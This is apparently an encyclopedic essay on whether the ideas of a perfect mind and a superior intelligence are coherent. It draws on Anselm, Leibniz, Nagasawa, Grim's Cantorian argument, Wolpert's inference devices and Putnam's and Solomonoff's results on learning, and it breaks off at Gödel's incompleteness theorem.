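# Perfect Minds and Superior Intelligence: Whether the Ideas Make Sense

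## What do "perfect mind" and "superior intelligence" mean?

A perfect mind could not be better in any respect that makes a mind good. A superior intelligence is one that stands above another in some ranking of minds. Theologians worked on the perfect mind first, because they ascribed one to God. Psychologists, logicians and computer scientists came to related ideas much later, when they began to measure intelligence and design artificial reasoners. Both phrases are incomplete until a writer specifies which respects count towards perfection and what the ranking measures. Two writers who leave this out can seem to disagree when they only mean different things by the same words.

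### Three kinds of perfection

One idea of a perfect mind is a mind that believes every truth and no falsehood, which philosophers call omniscience. Another is a mind that reasons without flaw. It never draws a conclusion that its premises don't support, never contradicts itself, and changes its beliefs exactly as far as the evidence warrants. A third is a mind whose achievements no other mind could surpass across some range of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use this third idea in their formal definition of intelligence, which adds up an agent's success over a vast range of environments.

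A mind can have one of flawless reasoning, omniscience and achievement without the others. A detective who reasons impeccably from two clues may still not know who committed the crime. A mind that knew every truth would have nothing left to infer, so it would never use its skill at inference. A lucky guesser can outscore a careful reasoner on a short quiz, and a mind that knew everything might have no goals to pursue.

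Being superior is also different from being perfect. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, grades a machine's performance in a domain (a class of problems) from subhuman up to "optimal", which means that doing better is impossible. It defines a superintelligence as a machine that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, which a careful human can already play without error, so a machine can play perfectly without being superhuman. A superhuman mind can also be imperfect. Arbital describes superintelligences as bounded. For example, one might be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could predict which way its estimate would err, since it would already have taken the human's reasons into account. The statistician I.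 J. Good similarly wrote of a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which compares the machine with the cleverest human rather than the best possible mind.

### Ability, aims and worth

"Superior" is also ambiguous. Calling one mind superior to another can mean that it is more able, because it solves more problems or harder ones. It can mean that the mind has better aims, as a kind but slow person has better aims than a brilliant poisoner. Or it can mean that the mind has greater moral worth, so that its life and interests count for more than the other's.

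In the fifth century, Augustine distinguished ability from aims in *The City of God*. In the order of nature, he wrote, living things rank above lifeless ones, sentient creatures above those without sensation, intelligent creatures above the merely sentient (men above cattle), and immortal angels above mortal men. People judging by usefulness rank things differently. Anyone would rather have bread in the house than mice, and buyers often pay more for a horse than for a slave. On the scale of justice, will and love matter greatly, and good men rank above bad angels. A bad angel still ranks above a good man in the order of nature, so the two scales must measure different things.

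Thomas Jefferson, himself a slaveholder, separated ability from worth. In a letter of 25 February 1809, he thanked the French bishop Henri Grégoire for a book on the literature of Black writers and admitted that he had expressed doubts about the natural understanding of Black people. But whatever their degree of talent, he wrote, "it is no measure of their rights". His example was Isaac Newton, who surpassed others in understanding but was not therefore lord of their persons or property. Jefferson kept his doubts, and in a letter to Joel Barlow that October he rejected Grégoire's view that race has no bearing on intelligence. But the argument from Newton does not depend on those doubts, and would hold just as well if the supposed ranking were reversed or abolished.

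### The great chain of being and Anselm's formula

For many centuries, European writers ranked minds in a standard way. The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2003) retells this ranking in *Supermachines and Superminds* as the classical story of cognition. In this story, plants have souls that only nourish them, animals add perception and movement, and humans add reason. The stars think more perfectly than humans, ranks of angels are above the stars, and the mind of God is at the top. Historians call the full hierarchy, which also included lifeless matter at the bottom, the great chain of being. The Neoplatonists of late antiquity assembled it from ideas in Plato and Aristotle, and most educated Europeans accepted it until the late eighteenth century. Biologists eventually replaced its ranking of species with a branching tree.

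Each link in the chain keeps the powers of the links below it and adds something, so any two links have a definite order. Aristotle's own biology did not fit this pattern as neatly. He graded animals in more than one way, including by how developed their young are at birth, with man at the top. He also seems to have noticed that an animal superior to another in one trait may be inferior in a different one, and in that case it is hard to say which ranks higher.

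Anselm of Canterbury gave the best-known description of the greatest possible being. In *The Proslogium* (an eleventh-century work that scholars usually call the *Proslogion*), he described God as "a being than which nothing greater can be conceived" and used this description to argue that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* counts this as the first ontological argument. Anselm reasoned that even the fool who denies God understands the phrase, so the being exists at least in the fool's understanding. If it existed only there, one could conceive of it as existing in reality too, which is greater. One could then conceive of something greater than that than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is a contradiction. Anselm concluded that the being exists in reality as well.

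One can doubt the proof and still ask what the formula describes. For Anselm, greatness covers more than intellect. In the fifth chapter he wrote that God is "whatever it is better to be than not to be", giving just, truthful and blessed as examples. This suggests a way to list the qualities a perfect being must have, which is to include every quality that is better to have than to lack. It leaves open whether one being could have all of them together. Anselm also seems to have thought that the list would go beyond what we can conceive, since in a later chapter, quoted in Maitzen's *Anselmian Atheism*, he addresses God as "something greater than can be conceived". If he was right, no human list of perfections is sure to be complete.

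### Dominance, and the difference between greatest and maximal

Anselm's formula is negative. If nothing is greater than a certain being, it doesn't obviously follow that this being is at least as great as everything else. The difference is easiest to see in an invented example, where three minds each have a score out of ten on two tasks.

| Mind | Proving theorems | Finding a way home |
|---|---|---|
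| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, because A is better than B at theorems and worse at finding a way home. Two minds are incomparable, as A and B are, when neither dominates the other and they do not do equally well on every task.

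A total order ranks every pair of minds, while a partial order such as dominance can leave some pairs, like A and B, unranked. In a partial order, "the best" can mean either a greatest mind, which is at least as good as every other, or a maximal mind, which no other mind dominates. Among A, B and C, both A and B are maximal, but none of the three is greatest. If we added a mind D with scores of 9 and 8, D would be the greatest, and A and B would no longer be maximal. There may also be no maximal mind, as in an endless series where each mind dominates the one before it.

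Read literally, "than which nothing greater" describes a maximal being, and A and B would both fit the phrase within their small world. Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991), in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, treat Anselm's phrase as a definite description, an expression of the form "the so-and-so", which refers only if exactly one thing fits it. They chose a logic that does not itself guarantee that exactly one thing fits, because they thought showing this requires premises from outside logic. One premise that would rule out rivals is that, of any two different beings, one is greater than the other. If "greater" means dominance, A and B are a counterexample to that premise, so a defender of a single greatest being must either mean something else by "greater" or show that the real candidates are not like A and B. Oppenheimer and Zalta note that David Lewis had suggested reading the phrase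 as "whatever is such that nothing greater can be conceived", which assumes neither that there is at least one such thing nor that there is at most one.

How minds rank in intelligence depends on which feature the ranking uses, and Steinhart offers several for finite minds. One is a table that pairs a mind's own states and its surroundings with what it perceives, believes or wills. A mind is at least as intelligent as another if its table includes the other's. This ranking is partial, because two minds are incomparable if each one's table contains something missing from the other's. Another proposal ranks minds by the logical language in which they think, from simple combinations of whole sentences up to languages that can express possibility and belief. Steinhart puts these languages in a single series, so any two of them have a definite order. A mind could presumably rank high by its language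 and still lack many of the perceptions in the table of a mind with a lower-ranked language.

The same vocabulary clarifies Arbital's definition. A mind dominates every human on the domains considered if it is either far ahead of all humans or optimal in each domain, and far ahead in at least one. The definition does not settle how two such minds would compare. They tie wherever both are optimal, but either could be ahead elsewhere.

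### "Smarter than" and "twice as smart"

Even a total order of minds from least to most intelligent would not show how much more intelligent one mind is than another, just as the finishing order of a race does not show whether the winner took half as long as the runner-up. Calling one mind "twice as smart" as another requires a scale with equal units and a zero that means no intelligence. The Celsius scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio.

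If the theorem scores in the table record only who did better than whom, squaring them loses no information. The scores 9, 5 and 4 become 81, 25 and 16, which are in the same order, and A and B still dominate C. But A's score goes from a little over twice C's to about five times C's, so the ratio reflects the choice of scale and not a fact about the minds. Totals also depend on the scale. B's total is ahead of A's by 13 to 12 with the original theorem scores, but A's is ahead by 84 to 33 with the squared ones. Anyone who adds scores into one figure has therefore assumed more than an order for each task, and has also chosen a weighting, that is, how much each task counts.

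### Degree and kind

People who speak of a superior intelligence sometimes mean one with more of what we have and sometimes one with something we lack. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), calls the first a difference in degree and the second a difference in kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with two triangles of different area. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and on Adler's account finding more makes us surer that there is a difference in kind but does not enlarge it. Two things can also differ in both ways at once, so a long list of shared traits does not show that they differ only in degree.

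Adler also distinguishes between superficial and radical differences in kind. A difference in kind is superficial if a difference in degree causes it, and radical if not. Ice, water and vapour seem to differ in kind, since we can walk on the first, swim in the second and inhale the third. But they are all the same substance with its molecules moving differently, which is a difference in degree. Adler hesitates to give any example of a radical difference from nature below the human level, because he expects that someone would find a difference in degree underneath.

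Neither sort of difference amounts to superiority by itself. Having angles doesn't make a triangle better than a circle. A mind dominates another if it has a capacity the other lacks and matches it in everything else. If each has a capacity the other lacks, as with a bat that hunts by echo and a human who does algebra, they differ in kind but neither dominates.

These distinctions divide loose talk of perfect and superior minds into separate questions. Could a single mind know every truth and have every other excellence? Could any mind reason and learn without flaw? If intelligence is success across many tasks, is there a most intelligent possible agent? It is also unclear when two minds can be ranked, and whether one general ability underlies success at different tasks, which bears on Kevin Kelly's attack on the idea of a ladder of intelligence. Comparing very different minds fairly is a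 practical difficulty, and it is more speculative to ask whether some mind could surpass ours in kind. If one mind is more intelligent than another, is it therefore better, or do others owe it more?

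## Can one mind know everything and have every other excellence?

Gottfried Leibniz thought that Anselm's proof had a gap, because it argued from the description of a perfect being to its existence without first showing that such a being is possible. In an essay of 1684 he gave the example of "the fastest motion", a phrase we understand even though it describes something impossible. If a wheel turned with the fastest possible motion and one of its spokes extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would travel round a larger circle in the same time. It would therefore move faster than the rim, which contradicts the supposition. (Relativity does set a top speed, but that limit is a law of physics and doesn't follow from the idea of motion alone.) "The most perfect mind" might also describe something impossible.

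Leibniz tried to meet his own demand in a short paper of 1676, which he showed to Spinoza. He defined a perfection as a simple quality that is positive and has no limits. If two perfections, A and B, could not belong to the same being, this would be a necessary truth. Leibniz held that every necessary truth is either self-evident or provable by analysing its terms. But A and B are simple, so they have no parts to analyse, and nobody finds it self-evident that they are incompatible. He concluded that any number of perfections could belong to one being.

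The argument probably does not apply to minds. Knowledge does not look simple, since knowing something seems to involve at least believing it and being right. Simple qualities also seem able to exclude each other. Nothing can be red all over and green all over, though neither colour appears to have parts that contradict the other's. Leibniz could answer that colours only seem simple to us, but then we need some way to tell which qualities really are simple. The argument also does not solve the problem raised by the wheel. Knowledge and power come in degrees, and showing that they are compatible does not show that either has a highest degree.

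Kurt Gödel studied Leibniz's version and later recast it in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. He used axioms about what he called positive properties to prove that each such property could belong to something. To apply this result to God, he also had to assume that having all the positive properties is itself a positive property, which comes close to assuming that they are compatible.

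### Maximal greatness and the maximal God

Alvin Plantinga's modern ontological argument has only one premise, that a maximally great being is possible. Oppy sets out the argument in his *Review of Nagasawa, Y. (2017) Maximal God* using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A being is maximally excellent in a world if it is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good there, and maximally great if it is maximally excellent in every world. So if any possible world contains a maximally great being, that being is maximally excellent in every world, including ours.

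The step is valid if what is possible does not vary from world to world, as most philosophers who discuss the argument assume. But the reverse argument is equally valid. If even one world lacks a maximally excellent being, then no world contains a maximally great one. Someone undecided about God has little reason to accept one of these possibilities over the other.

There are also many arguments that no being could have all three attributes. Nagasawa (2008), in *A New Defence of Anselmian Theism*, sorts them by where the supposed conflict lies. Some concern a single attribute, such as the question of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone that it cannot lift. Others concern a conflict between attributes. One such argument is that a perfectly good God could not kill innocent children, although even humans have the power to do so. David Blumenfeld argued that nobody fully understands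 fear and frustration without having felt them, and that an omnipotent being cannot feel them. In the problem of evil, the supposed conflict is between the attributes and a fact about the world, the existence of evil.

Theists have answered these arguments one at a time for some nine hundred years. Nagasawa instead proposes that God has "the maximal consistent set of knowledge, power and benevolence". On this view, if omniscience is impossible or conflicts with omnipotence, God has the best possible combination. Nagasawa claims only that nobody has shown that Anselm's formula requires omniscience, not that God lacks it.

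Nagasawa describes several ways the formula could fit a being that is not omniscient. God might not know one truth that no being can know. God might not know a truth that a lesser being knows, just as a mother who knows far more than her son may not know how many assignments his teacher gave him today. God might even know less than some other being and still be greater overall, because of superior power or goodness. Nagasawa doesn't argue that these scenarios are really possible, only that critics have not ruled them out.

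In his later book, *Maximal God*, Nagasawa held that this description meets Leibniz's demand automatically. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as writing that the concept is "by definition internally coherent", because its components are consistent with one another. But "the largest possible whole number" is built in the same way, and there is no such number even though every whole number is possible. Requiring consistency rules out contradictions within each combination of knowledge, power and goodness, but it does not show that there is a greatest combination. Nagasawa himself wrote in 2008 that if these attributes could increase without end, nothing would satisfy Anselm's formula.

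### Is there only one best combination?

Even if there is a top, several combinations might share it. Logicians call a consistent set of statements maximal if adding any further statement would produce a contradiction, and there are usually many such sets. Suppose we could score beings out of ten for knowledge, power and goodness, and that full power excludes full goodness. One being might score 10, 10 and 9, and another 10, 9 and 10. Each beats the other on one score, so if nothing better is possible, both are maximal but neither is the greatest.

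Choosing between them requires weighting power against goodness. Nagasawa assumes that a being's overall greatness depends on its knowledge, power and benevolence, but this doesn't settle how much each counts. He admits that it is hard to compare a being who can perform only three simple tasks with one who knows only ten truths. Thomas Morris, another defender of Anselm's God, rejects a single scale for all beings and requires only that God be comparable with each of them. A God who is ahead in every respect meets this requirement easily, but if God knows less than some rival, we need a way to decide how much goodness makes up for the missing knowledge. A weighting can also produce ties, as equal weights do in the example, where both beings total 29.

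We can't measure knowledge by counting truths either. Nagasawa supposes that God lacks one truth and the next greatest being lacks two. But any mind that lacks one truth lacks infinitely many, because it also doesn't know the conjunction of that truth with "two and two make four", with "two and three make five", and so on. We can still rank one mind above another if the first knows everything the second knows and more. When each knows something the other doesn't, we need to judge which truths matter more. Nagasawa notes that his defence could use such a qualitative account instead of counting truths.

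Oppy raises a further difficulty for the ontological argument. "The maximal combination" could mean the best in a given world or the best in any world. On the first reading, every world may have a best being, but the same being need not be best in each. On the second, our own world may contain nothing that good. The argument needs a single being that is best in every world, and neither reading provides one. Oppy also thinks it plausible that all possible worlds contain only natural things, and he points out that the best possible beings would then be evolved creatures much like us.

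### Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths

Patrick Grim argued in the 1980s that omniscience fails on its own, before we ask whether it fits with anything else. His argument adapts Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three truths, for instance, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. Cantor showed that the same holds for infinite sets. Grim concluded that there are always more truths than any set of truths contains. Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, give a version that spells out the contradiction:

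1. Suppose there is a set T that contains every truth and nothing else.
2. For each subset of T there is a truth about that subset, for example that all its members are true. Different subsets have different truths about them.
3. Each of these truths is itself in T, and may or may not belong to the subset that it is about. Let R be the set of those that do not.
4. R is a subset of T, so there is a truth about R. Call it r.
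5. If r is not in R, then r lies outside the subset it is about, so it meets the condition for being in R. If r is in R, it must meet that condition, so it lies outside the subset it is about. That subset is R, so r is not in R.

Either way we get a contradiction, so the set T does not exist. Grim reasoned that an omniscient being's knowledge would form exactly this set, and concluded that no being is omniscient.

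Plantinga and Grim argued about this in letters published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993). Plantinga was willing to grant that there is no set of all truths, but he replied that omniscience requires only that for every proposition, God knows whether it is true. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true, and this doesn't seem to require gathering all propositions into a set.

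Grim answered that logicians explain words like "every" using a set of things the word ranges over. If "every proposition" needs a set of all propositions, the same argument defeats it. Plantinga thought this got the order of explanation backwards. To explain "everything is F", logicians say that every member of the set is F, so they must already understand "every".

Grim then restated his argument without sets. Suppose that some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and pair each truth with a property that applies to at least one truth. Consider the property of being a truth that lacks the property paired with it. No truth can be paired with this property, because that truth would have the property if and only if it lacked it. So there are more such properties than truths. But for each property there is a separate truth, for example that it is a property, so there must be more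 truths than there are truths.

Plantinga accepted that the argument does not need sets, but he denied that this last property exists. In the simplest case, where each property is paired with itself, it would be the property of being a property that does not apply to itself, which leads to paradox. Grim objected that mathematicians rely on the same kind of construction, for example to show that there are more real numbers than fractions. He also thought that if the supposed property is only a condition, the argument can start again, because there is a truth about each condition. Plantinga replied that when plausible claims lead to a contradiction, we should give up the least plausible. He was surer that every proposition is true or not true than that this complicated property exists.

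Plantinga also turned Grim's conclusion against itself. If no proposition is about all propositions, then that claim, which is about all propositions, does not exist either. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and stopped asserting the general conclusion. He wrote that he would instead wait for someone to propose a particular omniscient being and then show that it missed something. Plantinga answered that even those arguments would have premises about all propositions. Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga won decisively. That seems too strong, because although Plantinga showed that Grim could not consistently state his conclusion, he had only intuition to guide him on which step of Grim's argument to reject. Grim later became more cautious. In *The Being That Knew Too Much*, he insisted that at least three of his four main arguments show omniscience to be impossible, but gave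 the Cantorian one "a more complicated status".

### Plurals, and how far the problem spreads

We can also speak about all truths by using plurals. The logician George Boolos argued that a phrase like "some critics" refers to the critics themselves and not to a set of them. Zalta, in *The Metaphysics of Plural Quantification*, quotes his conclusion that plurals do not commit us to any "extra items" beyond those we already accept. A defender of omniscience can then say that there are some things, the truths, and that God knows each of them.

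Grim thought that appealing to ordinary language in this way gives a notion of omniscience outside any logic we have. More importantly, he answered that the argument also works with plurals. If, for any truths we select, there is a separate truth about exactly those truths, the contradiction comes back, with "some truths" in place of "subset". A defender who uses plurals must therefore deny that every selection of truths has a truth of its own. Grim found this hard to accept, because it would mean that there are some things about which there is nothing true to say.

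Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, questions whether "truth" is a proper sortal, a term that tells us what counts as one thing of a kind. "Horse" does this, but "red thing" arguably does not. On this view, the lack of a set of truths doesn't show that God's knowledge is missing something.

Lampert and Waldrop argue that the same problem arises for any mind that knows all the trivial truths of the form "this is identical to itself", even if it knows nothing else. For any set of such truths, there is another truth of that form, namely that the set is identical to itself, so these truths do not form a set. Plantinga and Grim had already agreed that the puzzle is not limited to theology, since it affects anyone who says that no proposition is both true and false.

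Lampert and Waldrop also discuss an argument of Grim's that resembles the Liar paradox. It uses the sentence "God does not believe that this sentence is true". If the sentence is true, there is a truth that God doesn't believe. If it is false, God believes a falsehood. They show that a variant creates a problem for any being that believes nothing false and accepts everything provable in logic, even if it is ignorant of much else. They conclude that the paradox is as much a problem for the idea of a perfect logical reasoner as for omniscience. But these sentences refer to themselves, so a general solution to the Liar might also resolve the problems they raise.

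### What only I can know

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round. Eventually Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to deal with the sack in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed what he did only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

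Norman Kretzmann had already raised a related problem for omniscience in 1966. If God knows everything, he must know what Jones knows when Jones knows that he himself is in hospital. But anyone else can know only that Jones is in hospital. Jones could know that without realizing that he was Jones, if he had forgotten his name and read the news in a newspaper. If only Jones can know the first-person truth, then an omniscient being would have to be Jones. Kretzmann made a similar argument about time. To know that it is now cold in the sun room (Lampert and Waldrop's example), a mind must know what time it is, so its knowledge must change as time passes. He concluded that a perfect being cannot be omniscient if it never changes.

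Perry's own answer was to separate what we believe from how we believe it. When he realised that he was making a mess, he believed the same thing as an onlooker who pointed at him and thought "he is making a mess", but he believed it through a different state of mind. If Perry was right, God can know every fact about the shopper without being able to think of him as "I". But God would still lack one way of grasping those facts, which matters if perfection includes every way of grasping a fact.

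David Lewis went further in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every proposition true of their world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that self-knowledge consists in ascribing properties to oneself, not in knowing more propositions. A perfect mind could ascribe to itself all the properties it has. Not ascribing to itself the property of leaking sugar is no defect, because that ascription would be false.

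Others accept that first-person truths exist but hold that an omniscient mind need not know other people's first-person truths. A ranking of minds needs something like this restriction, even though it looks arbitrary. Suppose one mind ranks above another only if it knows everything the other knows and more. If each of us knows something that nobody else can know, then no mind ranks above any of us, however little else we know. We could avoid this by asking whether a mind knows its own place in the world instead of whether it shares everyone else's point of view.

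### Wolpert's inference devices

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) argues that no such intellect could exist inside the universe, whatever the laws of physics are.

Wolpert starts with the set of all histories of the universe that its laws allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on that set. For each history, the setup function gives the device's configuration, including its data, its program and the yes-or-no question it must answer, and the conclusion function gives its answer. A computer that makes forecasts, a recording system that someone can query and a scientist with a telescope all fit this description. A device infers a variable if, for each value the variable can take, there is a setup with which the device correctly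 answers whether the variable has that value, in every history that contains the setup.

For every device, there is a yes-or-no variable that it cannot infer. Suppose a computer in a clockwork universe displays its answer at noon. Take all the possible noon states in which the display reads "yes", and let the laws carry them forward to midnight. Now ask the computer whether the universe at midnight will be outside the resulting group of midnight states. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the group. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside, because classical laws never lead two different states to the same later one. The computer is wrong in both cases. More time, more computing power or a program that included the correct answer would not help. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), allows that a device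 may fail to reach a conclusion, but a device that gives no answer has not inferred anything.

Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusions if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. He illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each location, each with its spin up or down. One device has the row as its setup and the purple particle's spin as its conclusion. The other uses the column and the yellow particle's spin.

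One device can infer the other, but they cannot both do so. To infer the yellow spin, the purple device needs one row in which the two spins always match, so that it can answer "is yellow up?", and another in which they always differ, so that it can answer "is yellow down?". The yellow device needs one column in which the spins always match and another in which they always differ. If both devices had what they need, a row in which the spins always match would cross a column in which they always differ, and the spins at the crossing would have to both match and differ.

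This proof fails if setting up one device restricts how the other can be set up, and Wolpert notes that the two may then infer each other. He also defines a stronger relation, in which one device can fix any setup of the other and still infer what the other will conclude. Two devices cannot both have this relation to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable, so a universe could contain at most one device that has it to all the others.

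The results depend on strict requirements. A device must be able to guarantee a correct answer, so a forecaster who is nearly always right does not count. It must also be able to answer both a question and its opposite. Wolpert proves that for any single variable, some device could infer it, so the results don't identify any fact that is beyond every device. Most importantly, the device's answers are part of the history it has to infer, which is why it can always fail on questions about its own answers. A God outside the universe, whose thoughts are not events in its history, would not be an inference device in this sense. But if he announced his answers inside the universe, the same limits would apply to what he could announce, though not to what he knew.

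### Knowing everything that a mind can know

One way to respond to many of these difficulties is to weaken the requirement that a perfect mind know everything. Lampert and Waldrop report that William Hasker, Richard Swinburne and Peter van Inwagen all hold that God knows every truth he is able to know, which on the standard version excludes some truths about what people will freely choose. This requirement alone is too weak for perfection, because a mind that could know only one truth, and did know it, would meet it. For a knower to be perfect, it must also be impossible for any mind to know more.

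Whether this is still perfection depends on why the mind lacks a truth. If no possible mind could know that truth, then the perfect mind could not be better in that respect. Oppy's *Perfection, Near-Perfection, Maximality, and Anselmian Theism* distinguishes ideal excellence from the greatest possible excellence, and such a mind would have the greatest possible excellence even if the ideal were omniscience. If another mind could know the missing truth, then by that standard the other mind is better in one respect. Calling the first mind the best overall then requires deciding how much the missing knowledge matters. A mind could also know everything on such a list without being good, unless perfect knowledge somehow brings goodness with it.

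Romerales (2025), in *The Slippery Slope of Perfect Being Theology*, criticises this defence of the perfect being for lowering the standard. When two of God's properties conflict, Nagasawa's approach lets theists downgrade either one. Others have since defended a God who need not be the highest possible being at every moment, which Romerales calls a "mini-maximal" being. The complaint is fair if theists lower the standard only to protect a conclusion they already hold. Nagasawa replies that God's attributes stay the same and only our understanding of them changes.

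That reply still assumes there is a highest possible degree of knowledge. Late in their letters, Plantinga suggested that omniscience could mean maximal perfection in knowledge, however one defines that. Grim answered that if every degree of knowledge had a greater one above it, nothing could have the maximum. Plantinga agreed that the Cantorian arguments might show that there is no highest degree, but he remained unconvinced that they do. If they did, a perfect knower would be impossible for the same reason as Leibniz's fastest wheel.

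## Can a mind reason and learn without flaw?

Flawless reasoning seems a more modest ideal than omniscience, since it requires only that a mind draw the right conclusions from the evidence it has. A flawless reasoner would learn any pattern its experience could reveal and accept everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

### Putnam's argument against a cleverest learner

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In a simple version of the problem, a predictor guesses each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. A sequence is computable if some program could produce it, and a predictor is computable if some program could make its predictions. Every computable sequence follows a rule, so a perfect learner ought to eventually learn the rule and stop making mistakes. Putnam proved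 that no computable predictor does this for every computable sequence.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. For example, the predictor might guess whichever digit has appeared more often so far, and 0 when there is a tie.

| Step | Digits so far | Prediction | Actual digit |
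|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues as 101010 forever, and the predictor is wrong every time. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but reversing each of its guesses produces a different sequence that defeats it too. That sequence is always computable, because a program can run the predictor and do this. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, we choose a digit it gave a probability of at most one half. Its probabilities then never settle on the right digits.

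We can repair any one failure. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, describes a predictor that switches between two methods each time it makes a mistake. One method is the old predictor, and the other is a program that produces the sequence on which the old predictor fails. On any sequence it learns, the old predictor is always right after some point. If the new predictor kept making mistakes, it would eventually switch to the old one after that point and never err again. So the new predictor dominates the old one, meaning that it learns everything the old one learns and at least one sequence more. But the new predictor also has a sequence on which it always fails. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". No computable predictor is even maximal, because another always dominates it.

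Other pairs of predictors are incomparable. Belot gives each predictor an "evil twin" that reverses all its guesses, and the two never learn the same sequence.

Uncomputable predictors fail too if the sequence can be anything at all. Once a predictor has stopped making mistakes, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning leads to only one sequence that the predictor gets right from then on. There are only as many finite beginnings as there are whole numbers, but Cantor showed that there are more endless sequences than that. Belot also considers predictors that may keep making mistakes for ever, as long as the mistakes become vanishingly rare. Even then, if two players took turns extending a sequence, a player who wanted the predictor to fail could always beat one who wanted it to succeed.

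Most of these sequences have no pattern, so failing to predict them hardly seems like a flaw in a learner. Putnam's result is more troubling because the sequences in his argument do follow a rule.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to learn every computable pattern in 1964. One version of his predictor takes all the computable hypotheses about how likely each sequence is and averages them. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight above zero, and the weights total no more than 1. The predictor then gives a sequence *x* the probability

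ξ(*x*) = w₁μ₁(*x*) + w₂μ₂(*x*) + …

where μ₁(*x*) is the probability of *x* according to hypothesis 1, w₁ is the weight of that hypothesis, and so on. To predict the next digit, we compare the values of ξ for the sequence with a 0 added and with a 1 added. Hypotheses that have predicted well come to dominate the average.

The predictor can never do much worse than any hypothesis on the list. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(*x*) is at least as large as any one of them, such as w₁μ₁(*x*). Suppose we penalise a predictor by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The predictor's total penalty then exceeds that of hypothesis 1 by at most −log₂ w₁. If hypothesis 1 started with a weight of 1/1024, the gap is never more than 10, however long the sequence. If one of the hypotheses is true, the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability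 1.

Putnam's argument does not refute this predictor, because the predictor is uncomputable. To calculate the average, a program would have to list exactly the computable hypotheses, and another diagonal argument, like the one Grim used against omniscience, shows that no program can. Solomonoff's predictor still does badly on the sequence of opposite digits, but no program can produce that sequence, so it isn't one of the patterns the predictor had to learn.

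Leonid Levin later developed a rigorous version of the idea that also includes programs that may get stuck and never print another digit. A program can list all these programs and approximate their weighted average with estimates that rise towards the correct value. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend Solomonoff's approach and argue that computable hypotheses cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment", but they acknowledge that we never know how close an estimate is to the correct value.

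The predictions themselves are even harder to compute, because each is a ratio of two such averages. Sterkenburg shows that no program can produce estimates that rise towards the predictions. Suppose one could. We show the predictor a run of 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 passes one half, which must happen because the predictor learns unbroken runs of 1s. The estimate can only rise, so the true prediction is also above one half. We then make the next digit 0 and start another run of 1s. Repeating this gives a computable sequence on which the predictor favours the wrong digit infinitely often, which contradicts its ability to learn every computable sequence.

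Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. Such a method would have to learn every computable pattern and also be computable itself, and no method can do both. Sterkenburg also rejects Levin's version as the best compromise, because it fails both requirements and partly meeting them is not enough.

A mind without computational limits would not necessarily be a perfect learner. It could use Solomonoff's predictor, but that predictor has infinitely many versions with different weights, and they need not agree on the next digit. Belot's switching method also works for uncomputable predictors, so if we count uncomputable sequences as tasks, no uncomputable predictor is the cleverest learner either.

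Computational limits also affect which methods are worth using. In Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys*, a learner predicts a sequence that it knows is on a list of possibilities, ordered perhaps by simplicity. It always predicts with the earliest possibility that fits the data. If we ignore computation, this always works in the end, because the data eventually rule out every false possibility listed before the true one. But some programs can learn sets of patterns that no program using this method can learn. Any set of patterns that some program can learn can also be learned by a program that updates probabilities. However, such a program may never become very confident of its predictions, even though they are right, and it cannot always use everything it knows to set its starting probabilities.

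### Can a reasoner prove that it makes no mistakes?

A learner can, by bad luck, receive a misleading sequence of observations. Proof seems safer, because a valid proof from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. A perfect reasoner might therefore hope to prove that its own methods are sound.

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. No consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. So a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it.

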